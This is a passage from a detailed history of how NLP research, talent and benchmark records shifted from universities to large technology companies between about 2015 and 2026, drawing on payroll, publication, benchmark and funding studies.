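University groups were then among the leaders in neural translation. Minh-Thang Luong and two colleagues at Stanford published a simpler form of attention in 2015. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch at the University of Edinburgh dealt with rare words by splitting them into common fragments. Among entries to the field's 2016 translation competition that used only the supplied data, Edinburgh's neural systems were best or joint best in seven of the eight language directions they entered.

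In September 2016 Google began to replace its phrase-based translation service with a neural system, starting with Chinese to English. The network had an eight-layer encoder and an eight-layer decoder connected by attention, and it also split words into fragments. Training one model for the standard English–French test took about six days on 96 GPUs. In side-by-side comparisons judged by people, the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than the old one. These comparisons used simple, isolated sentences, so the improvement on longer or harder texts may have been smaller.

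Other companies made the same change with help from universities. Systran, whose rule-based software Google had once used, worked with Alexander Rush's group at Harvard to release OpenNMT, a free neural translation toolkit, in December 2016. Rush had been a postdoc at Facebook before he came to Harvard. Luong moved from Stanford to Google in 2016.

These networks still read a sentence one word at a time, which made poor use of chips designed for parallel work. Google's 2017 Transformer instead used attention to relate each word to every other word in the sentence, without reading them in order.

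From each word's vector, the network calculates three more: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key to score how relevant the second word is to the first. It then turns the scores into weights, as in the Montreal design, and takes the weighted average of the values. For a whole sentence the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and softmax converts the scores to weights. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, stops the scores from growing as d increases. A chip can do these calculations for every word at once. Since attention alone ignores word order, the network also adds a code for each word's position.

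The largest version scored 41.8 on the English–French test, where Sutskever's team had scored 34.8 three years earlier. Training took three and a half days on eight GPUs, not counting earlier trial runs. A well-funded university group could have bought those machines. Many of the model's parts came from elsewhere: attention from Montreal, word fragments from Edinburgh, layer normalisation (which stabilises training) from Toronto, and shortcut connections between layers from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

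Development of neural network software shifted from universities to companies. Bengio's laboratory in Montreal had written Theano, the program it used for its translation experiments. Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and Facebook released PyTorch in early 2017. In September 2017, the laboratory announced that it would stop developing Theano.

### Pay and departures in US payroll records

Hinton, Sutskever and Luong were exceptional researchers, so their moves do not show how common such moves were. Akcigit and colleagues used US payroll records to study a broader group of researchers, but NLP is only one of the seven fields they count as AI.

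In these records, the share of AI researchers working outside higher education rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The number at universities still grew over that period, from about 3,800 to 12,000, while the number elsewhere grew from 3,500 to 22,500.

Akcigit and colleagues found that the annual rate of departure from universities rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. They count people as having left if they now work mainly outside higher education but worked mainly at a university at some time in the previous three quarters. They divide this number by everyone who worked mainly at a university in those quarters. About 70% of those who left stayed out of universities over the next five years.

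Departures at this rate explain only part of the shift. Universities had about 11,000 AI researchers in the late 2010s, so a rate of 3% means about 330 departures a year. Employers outside universities had about 8,000 more AI researchers in the second half of the decade than in the first. Most of these additional researchers must have arrived in other ways, for example by publishing a first paper while already working for a company.

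The difference in pay grew mainly among the highest earners. The table gives the earnings needed to be in the top 1% or top 10% of AI researchers, in 2015 dollars.

| Group | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, outside universities | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top 1%, universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10%, outside universities | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Top 10%, universities | $183,500 | $185,700 |

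The gap between company and university pay at the top 1% level grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields it grew by 75%, so a general rise in what companies pay researchers explains only part of the increase. Company figures are probably too low because they leave out unexercised share options and capital gains, though they include exercised options and vested shares. University figures leave out consulting fees.

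Most researchers faced a much smaller difference in pay. In 2001–2010, men earned an average of $120,000 outside universities and $99,000 at universities. In 2011–2021, the averages were $158,000 and $93,000. Average university pay for AI researchers of both sexes fell 22% in real terms between 2001 and 2021. Akcigit and colleagues think much of this fall occurred because the group came to include more doctoral students and part-time teachers.

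Researchers also moved to companies for reasons other than money. The 2016 report *The Future of Computing Research* attributes most such moves to a subject becoming mature enough for companies to use, and gives language, speech and vision as recent examples. It also cites students who said that company jobs offered quick results and a less complicated life, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

Top pay began to rise sharply in the early 2010s, after Hinton's group won the image competition. Departures changed later, around 2017, mainly among young researchers. The share of AI researchers under 40 leaving universities each year rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, about six times the rate for older researchers. After 2017, the share of young researchers leaving each year for firms more than 20 years old with over 1,000 employees rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share leaving for all other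 employers stayed at about 2.6%.

Akcigit and colleagues connect this change to the Transformer, which worked better with more data and computing power and so suited large firms. The only evidence for the connection is that the dates fit, and large technology firms had already been expanding their AI laboratories for years. The age limit separating older from newer firms may also exaggerate the contrast between them. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so if the study measured a firm's age at the time of each move, moves to Google would have switched from the newer to the older category just after the apparent break. Facebook, founded in 2004, would have counted as a newer firm throughout. The age limit does not affect the rise in total departures among young researchers.

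Some researchers worked for companies without leaving their universities. Second jobs provided 6.3% of the earnings of university-based AI researchers before 2017 and 7.6% from 2017 to 2021. Among scientists in general, the share stayed at about 5%.

### What researchers produce after a move

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities with researchers of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. Comparing them with researchers who stayed would be misleading, because people who change jobs may differ from those who do not. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018. The study included researchers who left only if they had worked at universities for the four years before the move and outside them for four years from the year of the move, which excludes anyone who soon went back.

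| Outcome per year | Before leaving | Change after three years, relative to people who moved between universities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publishing a paper | 65% | 30 percentage points lower |
| Number of papers | 2.09 | 65% lower |
| Chance of patenting | 4% | 6 percentage points higher |
| Number of patents | 0.06 | 530% higher |
| Earnings | About 37% below the comparison group | 63% higher |

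Each person who left produced about 0.3 more patents a year, up from almost none, and 1.4 fewer papers. The patent estimate is rough. By the study's standard errors, the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 120% to 1,700%, while the fall in papers is probably between 57% and 71%.

The 63% gain in pay is relative to the comparison group. Those who left started well behind that group, probably because more of them were students or postdoctoral researchers, so a gain of that size would bring them roughly level rather than 63% ahead. The corresponding gain among scientists in all fields was 23%.

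Researchers choose whether to leave, so the figures do not measure the effect of moving a randomly chosen person. Papers, patents and earnings followed similar trends in the two groups before the move, which makes the comparison more convincing. But someone who had decided to build products instead of writing papers might have left for that reason, and would have published less anywhere. Some of the change also reflects moves outside technology companies, since researchers over 45 who left often went into health care, which counts as industry here. Companies keep some results private, so a fall in papers does not necessarily mean a fall in research.

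Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar result using different data and a narrower set of companies. They compared computer scientists around the world who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with those who took tenure-track university posts, the usual route to a permanent professorship. Five years later, those at the six firms were publishing 57% fewer papers relative to the comparison group. The fall was 46% for papers at AI conferences, including those on NLP, and 65% in other areas of computing.

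People who joined the six firms became about 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that others cited. They also became more likely to publish an AI paper in the most cited tenth, but less likely to publish such a highly cited paper in other areas. Average citations per paper would not show these differences.

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the moves reduced the number of published papers by about 1,050 in AI and 1,978 in other areas of computing a year. They advise caution, because people who later joined the firms were already increasing their output faster than the comparison group. The estimate is too high if these people were publishing more to get hired, and too low if the increase would have continued at a university. The calculation also assumes that they could have had careers like those of tenure-track researchers, which would have required universities to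 create many more posts.

### Whom companies recruit

Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used publication records to study which researchers leave universities. Of 60,701 AI researchers, 89% had listed only university affiliations, 3% had listed only company ones, and 8% had moved from a university to a company. The company share is far below the 68% in the payroll records, partly because the two studies cover different populations and partly because publication records don't track people after they stop publishing.

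The 4,751 people who moved published more than those who stayed (1.18 papers a year against 0.96) and received about three times as many citations per paper. These averages include work from after the move, so they do not show on their own that companies picked the most successful researchers. Jurowetzki and colleagues also modelled the chance of leaving over time. Researchers with more citations were more likely to leave, as were those working on deep learning (neural networks with many layers).

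The citation ranking of researchers who moved from universities to companies rose after the move and then slowly declined. Jurowetzki and colleagues interpret the decline as a loss of public knowledge, assuming the researchers would have stayed influential at universities. The early rise is consistent with the increase in highly cited AI papers at the six large firms. In a 2025 article summarised by Akcigit and colleagues, Jurowetzki and colleagues also found that researchers who move to companies produce less novel work. Both findings are based on published papers, and companies may publish only certain kinds of research.

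Companies might hire well-published people because they value papers, or those people might prefer company jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues separated the two explanations with data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that makes its reviews and rejected papers public. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020.

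Decisions on papers with middling scores were uncertain, so some were accepted and others with similar reviews were rejected. The researchers gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones in review scores, age, education, earlier papers and earlier employers. Among people not already at one of the six large firms, acceptance raised the chance of working at such a firm by 2.9 percentage points one year after the conference, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect reached 9.4 points in the third year for students and postdoctoral researchers, but was about 2 points for other university staff.

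Although the match was close, accepted papers still had average review scores 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale, so some of the effect may come from better work and not from acceptance itself. Even so, the result suggests that large companies used academic publication to choose whom to recruit, especially among people early in their careers.

Acceptance made male students and postdoctoral researchers more likely to join one of the six firms. Women became about 7 percentage points more likely to have a tenure-track post one to two years later, with no lasting increase in their employment at the six firms. This fits the payroll records, in which women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% at universities but only from 19% to 23% elsewhere.

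### Movement in both directions

Some researchers moved or returned from companies to universities, and others worked at both. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, took leave in 2017 to lead AI work at Google Cloud and returned to Stanford the next year. Yann LeCun kept a part-time post at New York University after Facebook hired him in 2013 to run its new AI laboratory.

Zhao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, who used nearly 268,000 publications to trace the careers of 1,444 leading computer scientists, all fellows of the Association for Computing Machinery. The study identified four main routes within and between universities and companies. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers who join companies bring methods and unwritten know-how with them, and practical problems from companies become subjects for university research. But the fellows are a small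 and mostly senior group. They can move between sectors more easily than new graduates, and their careers do not show whether departures and returns balance across the field.

Jurowetzki and colleagues counted researchers' moves between universities and companies and found a growing net flow towards companies. Miserocchi and colleagues looked at researchers employed by companies outside the six largest. Those who published an AI paper were more likely to move to a university the following year, but the increase in their chance of joining one of the six largest companies was nearly three times as large, at 1.5 percentage points.

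## 2018 to 2022: how companies came to hold the best results

In February 2018 researchers from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published ELMo, a language model that improved the best results on six standard tests. They had trained it in two weeks on three gaming graphics cards. Eight months later Google set a new record on the best known of those tests with a larger model, and by 2020 OpenAI had trained a model using several thousand times as much computation as ELMo.

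These models changed what a research group needed to compete. NLP researchers had usually trained a separate network for each task, using examples that people had labelled by hand. Pretrained word vectors helped a little, but each word had the same vector in every sentence, whether "bank" meant the side of a river or a lender. Language-model pretraining lets a network learn how words are used in context before it sees any labelled examples. It needs only unlabelled text, which is plentiful, so the main limit became the computing power a group could afford.

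### ELMo

Matthew Peters and colleagues trained two language models together on about 800 million words of news. One read each sentence from left to right and predicted the next word, while the other read from right to left. For each word wₖ in a sentence of n words, training increased

log P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁) + log P(wₖ | wₖ₊₁ … wₙ).

Each model had two layers of long short-term memory. To represent a word in its sentence, ELMo combines three vectors:

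ELMoₖ = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂).

Here h₀ depends only on the word's spelling, and h₁ and h₂ come from the two layers, each of which combines both reading directions. The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ add up to 1. The network for each task learns these weights and the overall scale γ, because different tasks use different layers. Peters and colleagues found that the lower layer worked better for identifying parts of speech and the upper layer for telling word senses apart.

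Other groups could add the vectors to an existing system without redesigning it. Across the six tests, adding them cut strong systems' errors by 6% to 20%.

In June 2018 OpenAI published the first GPT, which used the Transformer instead of long short-term memory. OpenAI trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, using eight GPUs for a month, then adjusted the whole network for each task. Earlier that year, Jeremy Howard of the University of San Francisco and Sebastian Ruder of the National University of Ireland, Galway, had shown that adjusting a whole pretrained network worked well for classifying text.

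### BERT

Jacob Devlin and three Google colleagues released BERT in October 2018. ELMo joins two models that each use the text on only one side of a word. BERT uses both sides at once, which would make ordinary next-word prediction trivial because the input would include the answer. So the Google team selected 15% of the word fragments in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover them from the rest. In "she paid the cheque in at the ___ on Main Street", the words on both sides help identify the missing one.

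Adapting BERT to a task requires very few additions to the model. To find an answer in a passage, for example, developers add only two vectors, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. Multiplying these by BERT's vector for each word in the passage gives scores, which softmax converts to probabilities that the answer starts or ends at that word. Adapting BERT to any of the paper's tests took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud machines, or a few hours on a GPU.

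Pretraining required the most computing. For the larger version, which had 340 million parameters, it took four days on 64 of Google's own TPU chips. This version did better than the 110-million-parameter one on every task the team tried, including those with only a few thousand labelled examples. Researchers had generally expected a large network to do badly with so few examples.

Facebook and the University of Washington tested how much further the same design could go with RoBERTa, a 2019 model about the size of the larger BERT. On development questions for a reading test, BERT scored 90.9. Longer and more careful training on similar text raised the score to 93.6, and ten times as much text, with still longer training, raised it to 94.6. Better training therefore helped more than extra text on this test, but it also required computing power, and the team's main experiments used 1,024 GPUs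 for about a day.

### GPT-3 and the returns to scale

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, and its training text came mostly from a filtered copy of the public web, plus books and Wikipedia. Users describe a task, usually with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text. Its parameters do not change during this process, so users do not have to collect thousands of labelled examples or retrain it.

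Researchers estimate the computation for training a model like this by multiplying its parameters by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) it reads, and then by six. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens, so the total is

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

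| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo (February 2018) | Ai2 and University of Washington | 94 million | 0.8 billion words, read ten times | 3 GPUs for two weeks; at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations |
| GPT (June 2018) | OpenAI | 117 million | About 0.8 billion words | 8 GPUs for a month; 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT, larger version (October 2018) | Google | 340 million | 3.3 billion words, read about 40 times | 64 TPU chips for four days; about 5 × 10²⁰ |
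| GPT-3 (May 2020) | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The ELMo figure is too high because it is based on the three cards running at full speed throughout. GPT-3's developers estimated the BERT figure, which may also be too high because they assumed more training text than Google's description implies.

GPT-3 set records on a few tests, but not on most. It raised the best score for predicting the last word of a story passage from 68% to 86%. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A BERT model trained on the tasks scored 69.0, and the best system trained on them scored 89.0.

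Its developers had reason to expect that a larger model would do better. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who was working with OpenAI, and his colleagues there published measurements of how prediction error falls as models grow. When text and computation are not the limit, the error L of a model with N parameters follows

L(N) ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Increasing a language model's parameters tenfold cut its error by about 16%, and this pattern held over several orders of magnitude. Error fell along similar curves with more text and more computation. A company could therefore estimate how much a larger budget would improve a model before spending the money. Few university groups could afford to train a model like GPT-3, for which the cloud company Lambda estimated a training cost of at least $4.6 million. OpenAI also kept GPT-3's weights private and sold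 access to the model, whereas Google had let anyone download BERT.

### Measuring companies' lead

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the change across all of AI in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (*Science*, 2023). They used a database of AI models, the records on 20 benchmarks, and papers from leading AI conferences.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
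| Companies' share of the ten largest models each year (three-year average) | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that companies, alone or with universities, held the benchmark records | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (from 2020) |
| Share of conference papers with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Three of the six benchmarks examined in detail concern language: judging whether a film review is positive, predicting words in news text, and translation. Until 2017, universities alone held the film-review record 77% of the time. From 2020, the record holders always included a company.

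*What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?*, a Brookings follow-up by the same researchers, reports that companies were involved in 26% of the benchmark records in 2013 and 90% in 2022. If the average before 2017 was 62%, companies must have been involved in well over half of the records by the middle of the decade, unless the earlier figure includes many years before 2013. Companies probably began to rise on these benchmarks before BERT, when the best systems were still small enough for a university to train.

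The 91% covers records set by companies "alone or with universities", so a record by a team of five doctoral students and one Google engineer counts the same as a record by Google alone. As with shares of papers, a matching figure for universities would overlap with this one. People who repeat the result tend to drop the qualifier. Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, gives the 91% as industry's share without mentioning universities.

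The 96% figure has a different weakness, because Ahmed and colleagues use the number of parameters as a stand-in for what a model can do. That was reasonable for models of similar design and training, but developers soon found large exceptions. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's sister company, trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training each model took about the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad test of school and professional subjects, while Gopher scored 60%.

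DeepMind's researchers summed up their experiments in a formula for the error of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The first term is error that no amount of training would remove. Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. The shortage of text adds 0.25 to its error and the shortage of parameters adds 0.05, for a total of 1.99. For Chinchilla, the shortage of text adds 0.16 and the shortage of parameters 0.08, for a total of 1.94.

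Later training can matter more than either quantity. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The 96% is therefore better evidence of who could pay for the largest training runs than of who had the best models. The first is close to what Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know about resources.

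A few very large models did involve universities. In 2022 Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters, which it trained on a cluster supplied by Zhipu, a company founded by researchers from the university. More than a thousand researchers collaborated on BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the training ran on a French public supercomputer.

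### The record on SQuAD

Stanford researchers released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, in 2016. It has more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia, and the answer to each is a stretch of words in the passage. Stanford kept the test questions private and ran the submitted models on them itself, which made the public ranking hard to manipulate.

The main score, F1, gives credit for partly correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is "1066" and a system gives "in 1066". Half of the words in its answer are correct (precision 0.5), and the answer includes every correct word (recall 1), so F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. The final score is the average F1 over all questions, out of 100, and people scored 91.2.

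| Date | Leading system | Developer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression | Stanford | 51.0 |
| November 2016 | BiDAF | University of Washington and Ai2 | 81.1 |
| November 2017 | A version of BiDAF with ELMo | Ai2 and University of Washington | 87.4 |
| January 2018 | SLQA+ and r-net+ | Alibaba and Microsoft | 88.6 and 88.5 |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 93.2 |
| Mid-2019 | XLNet | Carnegie Mellon University and Google | 95.1 |
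| 2020 | LUKE | Studio Ousia (a Japanese company), RIKEN and universities | 95.4 |
| 2022 | ANNA | LG | 95.7 |

(Several of the earlier scores, and BERT's, come from combining a number of networks. The last date is that of the paper.)

Until 2018 the leading groups competed mainly by designing networks for this kind of question. BiDAF, for example, uses attention both from the question to the passage and from the passage to the question. In January 2018 Alibaba and Microsoft both announced that their systems had outscored people, but the systems were ahead only on the share of answers that matched exactly and were still almost three points behind on F1.

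BERT passed the human F1 score with hardly any design specific to question answering, and later record holders also relied on large-scale pretraining. LUKE, which had authors at universities in Japan and the United States, started from the weights of Facebook's RoBERTa and added a way of representing named people, places and organisations. A group without a company's computing budget could therefore still set a record by building on a company's model.

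Carnegie Mellon and Google contributed unequally to XLNet's record results. The paper's two lead authors were doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, and it built on their earlier work on language models. Google provided the 512 TPU chips used for pretraining, which took about five and a half days. Ahmed and colleagues count such a result as a company result in their benchmark tally.

GLUE, a set of nine language tasks from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind, lasted an even shorter time. BERT scored 80.5 in October 2018, against 72.8 for the first GPT and 87.1 for people. By July 2019, Microsoft, the XLNet team and the RoBERTa team had all passed the human score. In October 2019, Google reached 90.3 with T5, which had 11 billion parameters.

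A system could pass the human score on SQuAD without reading as well as a person. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang at Stanford added a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages, without changing the right answers. The average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75 to 36. These systems predated BERT, but the experiment shows that a system can score well on a fixed set of questions and still have a serious weakness.

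As systems reached the top of these tests, public rankings became much less important. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, find that developers now present their results mainly in press releases and company blog posts, and choose which benchmarks to highlight. On SQuAD, by contrast, a university could compare its system directly with Google's because Stanford ran both on the same hidden questions.

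### The record at the WMT translation contest

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) still runs a contest of this kind every year. Its organisers come from both universities and companies. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) lists staff of Microsoft, Google, the University of Edinburgh and Charles University in Prague among the 2024 organisers. The main task used to cover only news but now covers many kinds of text. WMT (2026) describes it as a test of general translation ability in which people judge the systems.

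Each pair of languages has its own ranking, so no single result gives the winner of a whole year. The table lists English-to-German translation results up to 2020 and broader results after that.

| Year | Leading systems | Type of developer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Montreal and Edinburgh | Universities | Human judges, English–German |
| 2016 | Edinburgh | University | Human judges, English–German |
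| 2017 | LMU Munich | University | Human judges, English–German |
| 2018 | Facebook | Company | Human judges, English–German |
| 2019 | Facebook | Company | Human judges, English–German |
| 2020 | OPPO; Tohoku University, RIKEN and NTT | Company; mixed team | Human judges, English–German |
| 2021 | Facebook | Company | Automatic scores, first in 10 directions |
| 2022 | JD.com | Company | Automatic scores, first in 7 directions among systems using only permitted data |
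| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) and unnamed commercial services | Companies | Human judges, leading group in many directions |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Company | Human judges, leading group in 9 of 11 language pairs |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Company | Human judges, most wins |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), with five others close behind | Companies and a university, among others | Human judges, 16 language pairs |

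Facebook's winning systems used a lot of university research. In 2016 Rico Sennrich and colleagues at Edinburgh popularised back-translation, a way to use untranslated text for training. To build an English-to-German system, developers first train a German-to-English one and use it to translate ordinary German text. They then add the machine-made English sentences, paired with the German originals, to the training data. Facebook applied this method to hundreds of millions of German sentences.

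In 2019 Facebook also reranked its candidate translations with a method close to IBM's from 1993. For a source sentence x and candidate translation y, it chose the highest value of

log P(y | x) + λ₁ log P(x | y) + λ₂ log P(y),

where the λs set how much the second and third terms count. Those two terms are IBM's translation model and language model, now calculated by Transformers. Facebook's entries came first in all four directions that it entered that year.

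Large language models then replaced systems built only for translation. The 2025 contest judged 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers collected translations from the other 24, most of them language models, so a company could now win without entering. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports the most wins for Gemini 2.5, followed by a model from OpenAI. Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, which run older neural systems, scored below the language models on every task.

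A university was again among the leaders at WMT in 2026, which *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) counts as the 21st edition. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the human scores for 16 language pairs. Translations that people had written from scratch came first. The six strongest participating systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the University of Amsterdam's UvA-MT. The reanalysis implies that UvA-MT was only about two points behind Gemini on a 100-point scale.

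The Amsterdam team worked on how to use existing language models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model first produces a series of translations, prompted to refine its work. Language models then compare the candidates two at a time, and the one with the most votes wins. On the previous year's test, comparing candidates in this way chose better translations than scoring each one separately.

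Lumen appears to be the system described in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026). It has only 14 billion parameters and starts from one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Both cases suggest that a team can come close to the best commercial systems on a well-defined task without pretraining a very large model itself, although it may still depend on one that someone else pretrained.

The 2021 and 2022 results in the table deserve less weight than the others because they rest on automatic scores. Kanojia and colleagues used such a score to choose among translations from seven families of models, and Google's TranslateGemma scored highest on average. But human judges gave the chosen TranslateGemma translations an average of 54, compared with about 80 for those from Gemini or GPT-5.5. Developers may also tune systems to the same scores that are later used to evaluate them. This affects many benchmark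 records in translation, including the older test that Ahmed and colleagues used.

### Who sets the records, and whose ideas they use

Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, examined about 2,000 results on 25 AI benchmarks. They grouped the researchers and institutions behind the results into communities and checked which ones set new records. Communities that combined different kinds of institution, and those that kept returning to the same benchmark, were the most likely to do so. According to a summary in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), long-term collaborations between large technology companies and American or Asian universities dominated the records.

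This fits the history of SQuAD better than a simple handover from universities to companies does. But the study covers only some popular benchmarks and cannot show that collaboration caused the success. A well-funded company laboratory may attract university partners because it is already likely to succeed.

In *Who is leading in AI?*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) found that the computation used in Google's largest published training run grew about 10 million-fold over 11 years. OpenAI's and Meta's grew about a million-fold in six years, compared with about 4,000-fold for the average of notable AI systems. Google's laboratories led for much of the 2010s. OpenAI caught up quickly, helped by a partnership with Microsoft that began in 2019.

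Publication counts would have missed OpenAI almost entirely. Cottier and colleagues found only 163 papers from the company between 2010 and mid-2023, the fewest of the 23 companies they compared. That total includes 82 papers they added by hand because their database had not credited them to OpenAI. But its authors averaged about 96 citations a year each, compared with 47 at DeepMind and 26 at Microsoft.

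Cottier and colleagues also traced the origins of 26 technical ideas and checked which of the ten largest documented language models used each one. Google, not counting DeepMind, originated 14 of the ideas, and the ten models used them 55 times in total. OpenAI originated five ideas with 19 uses, and Meta three with 13. This order depends on what counts as an idea. Meta would move ahead of OpenAI in uses if the list left out giving a model examples in its prompt, which Cottier and colleagues credit to GPT-3.

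These figures rank companies and don't measure universities' contributions. Cottier and colleagues left out ideas that came from universities alone, such as Adam, the method most developers use to adjust a network's weights during training. They credited an idea to a company if the original paper listed a company affiliation, so they counted layer normalisation as Google's, although two of its three authors were at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked for both.

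BERT and GPT-3 also rely on university research beyond what they inherited from the Transformer. Shortly before the first GPT, Dan Hendrycks at Berkeley and Kevin Gimpel at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago devised the activation function that both models use (the step that lets a network learn more than weighted sums). Researchers at Toronto and MIT assembled the collection of books on which Google trained BERT. BERT's training task of filling in hidden words is a version of the cloze test, which Wilson Taylor devised at the University of Illinois in 1953 to measure how readable a text is.

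## 2018 to 2022: company authors, funding and models in NLP papers

After 2018, many NLP papers depended on a Google model even when nobody at Google helped write them. A count of authors' employers leaves out this dependence, as well as the grants companies gave professors and the internships they gave students.

### Company authors in the Anthology

Abdalla and colleagues found that the share of Anthology papers with an author from one of the 100 largest listed technology firms rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. The share rose more at the leading conferences between 2013–2015 and 2019–2021, from 5% to 20% at ACL and from 3% to about 25% at EMNLP.

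The growth rate depends on the list of firms, which suits recent years better than earlier ones. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, searched more broadly, looking for brand names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH" in the affiliations on 58,687 papers from the field's own conferences, journals and workshops. By this method, 27.65% of the papers had a company author. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024.

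Their yearly totals imply an average of at least 16% for 2000 to 2018, so the peak was at most a little over twice the earlier average. Both studies find a rise from about 2018, but the near-tripling in five years applies only to today's giants, not to companies in general.

Name matching probably caused some errors too. Only 10% of the company papers that Bosten and Kleinberg found have no university author, compared with 28% in Zhao and colleagues' count for ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. The two studies cover different years and venues, which could explain the gap, but misclassifying some company laboratories as research institutes would also produce it.

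Company authors were most common at EMNLP (35% of papers over the whole period), followed by ACL and the journal TACL (32% each). They were least common at workshops (18%).

Microsoft has the most papers in Abdalla and colleagues' data, ahead of IBM, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. This ranking is more useful than the percentages the study gives for each company. The study describes them as shares of all papers, but that cannot be right, because the leading firms' percentages add up to far more than the 14% that all 100 firms reached in 2022.

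Some of the closest partnerships were between companies and nearby universities. Microsoft, based near Seattle, often published with the University of Washington. Salesforce, which has its Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, often published with Nanyang Technological University there.

### Grants, scholarships and internships

Few NLP authors report their funding in their papers, so Abdalla and colleagues looked for it in the CVs and websites of 681 people who had published at ACL 2022.

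| Group at ACL 2022 | All | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors working in industry | 30% | 35% | 31% | 19% |
| Faculty who had received company funding | 66% | 72% | 69% | 38% |
| Students with a company scholarship or internship | 74% | 81% | 75% | 65% |

European faculty were about half as likely as American faculty to have had company funding, but the gap between European and American students was much smaller. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that younger Europeans may be more willing to take company funding, or more dependent on it. It may also be easier for students to spend a summer at a company abroad than for professors to win grants from one.

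The 66% covers any company grant or research award, of any size, at any point in a career. A professor who once received a small gift from Google counts the same as one whose laboratory is funded by companies. The figure therefore measures how common these ties are, but gives little indication of how much of the field's research companies pay for.

Missing CVs are a more serious problem, because the percentages leave out people whose funding history the annotators could not find. Annotators were instructed to mark a professor's grants as "Unknown" if the website listed none, since an established professor has probably won some. Suppose 30 of 100 professors were marked "Unknown". The reported 66% would then represent 46 of the other 70, and the true figure could be between 46% and 76%. The direction of the error is also uncertain, because professors with company ties might be more likely to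 advertise them or more likely to leave them out.

Another annotator repeated the work for 20 people. The two sets of labels agreed 85% of the time on whether someone had company grants, but only 71% of the time on internships, where random guessing would give 50%. They agreed on the exact list of companies 54% of the time for grants and 43% for internships. Most disagreements arose because one annotator found information the other had missed. The yes-or-no figures are therefore usable as rough estimates, but the ranking of donors, which Alphabet leads with 18% of the grants, is less certain.

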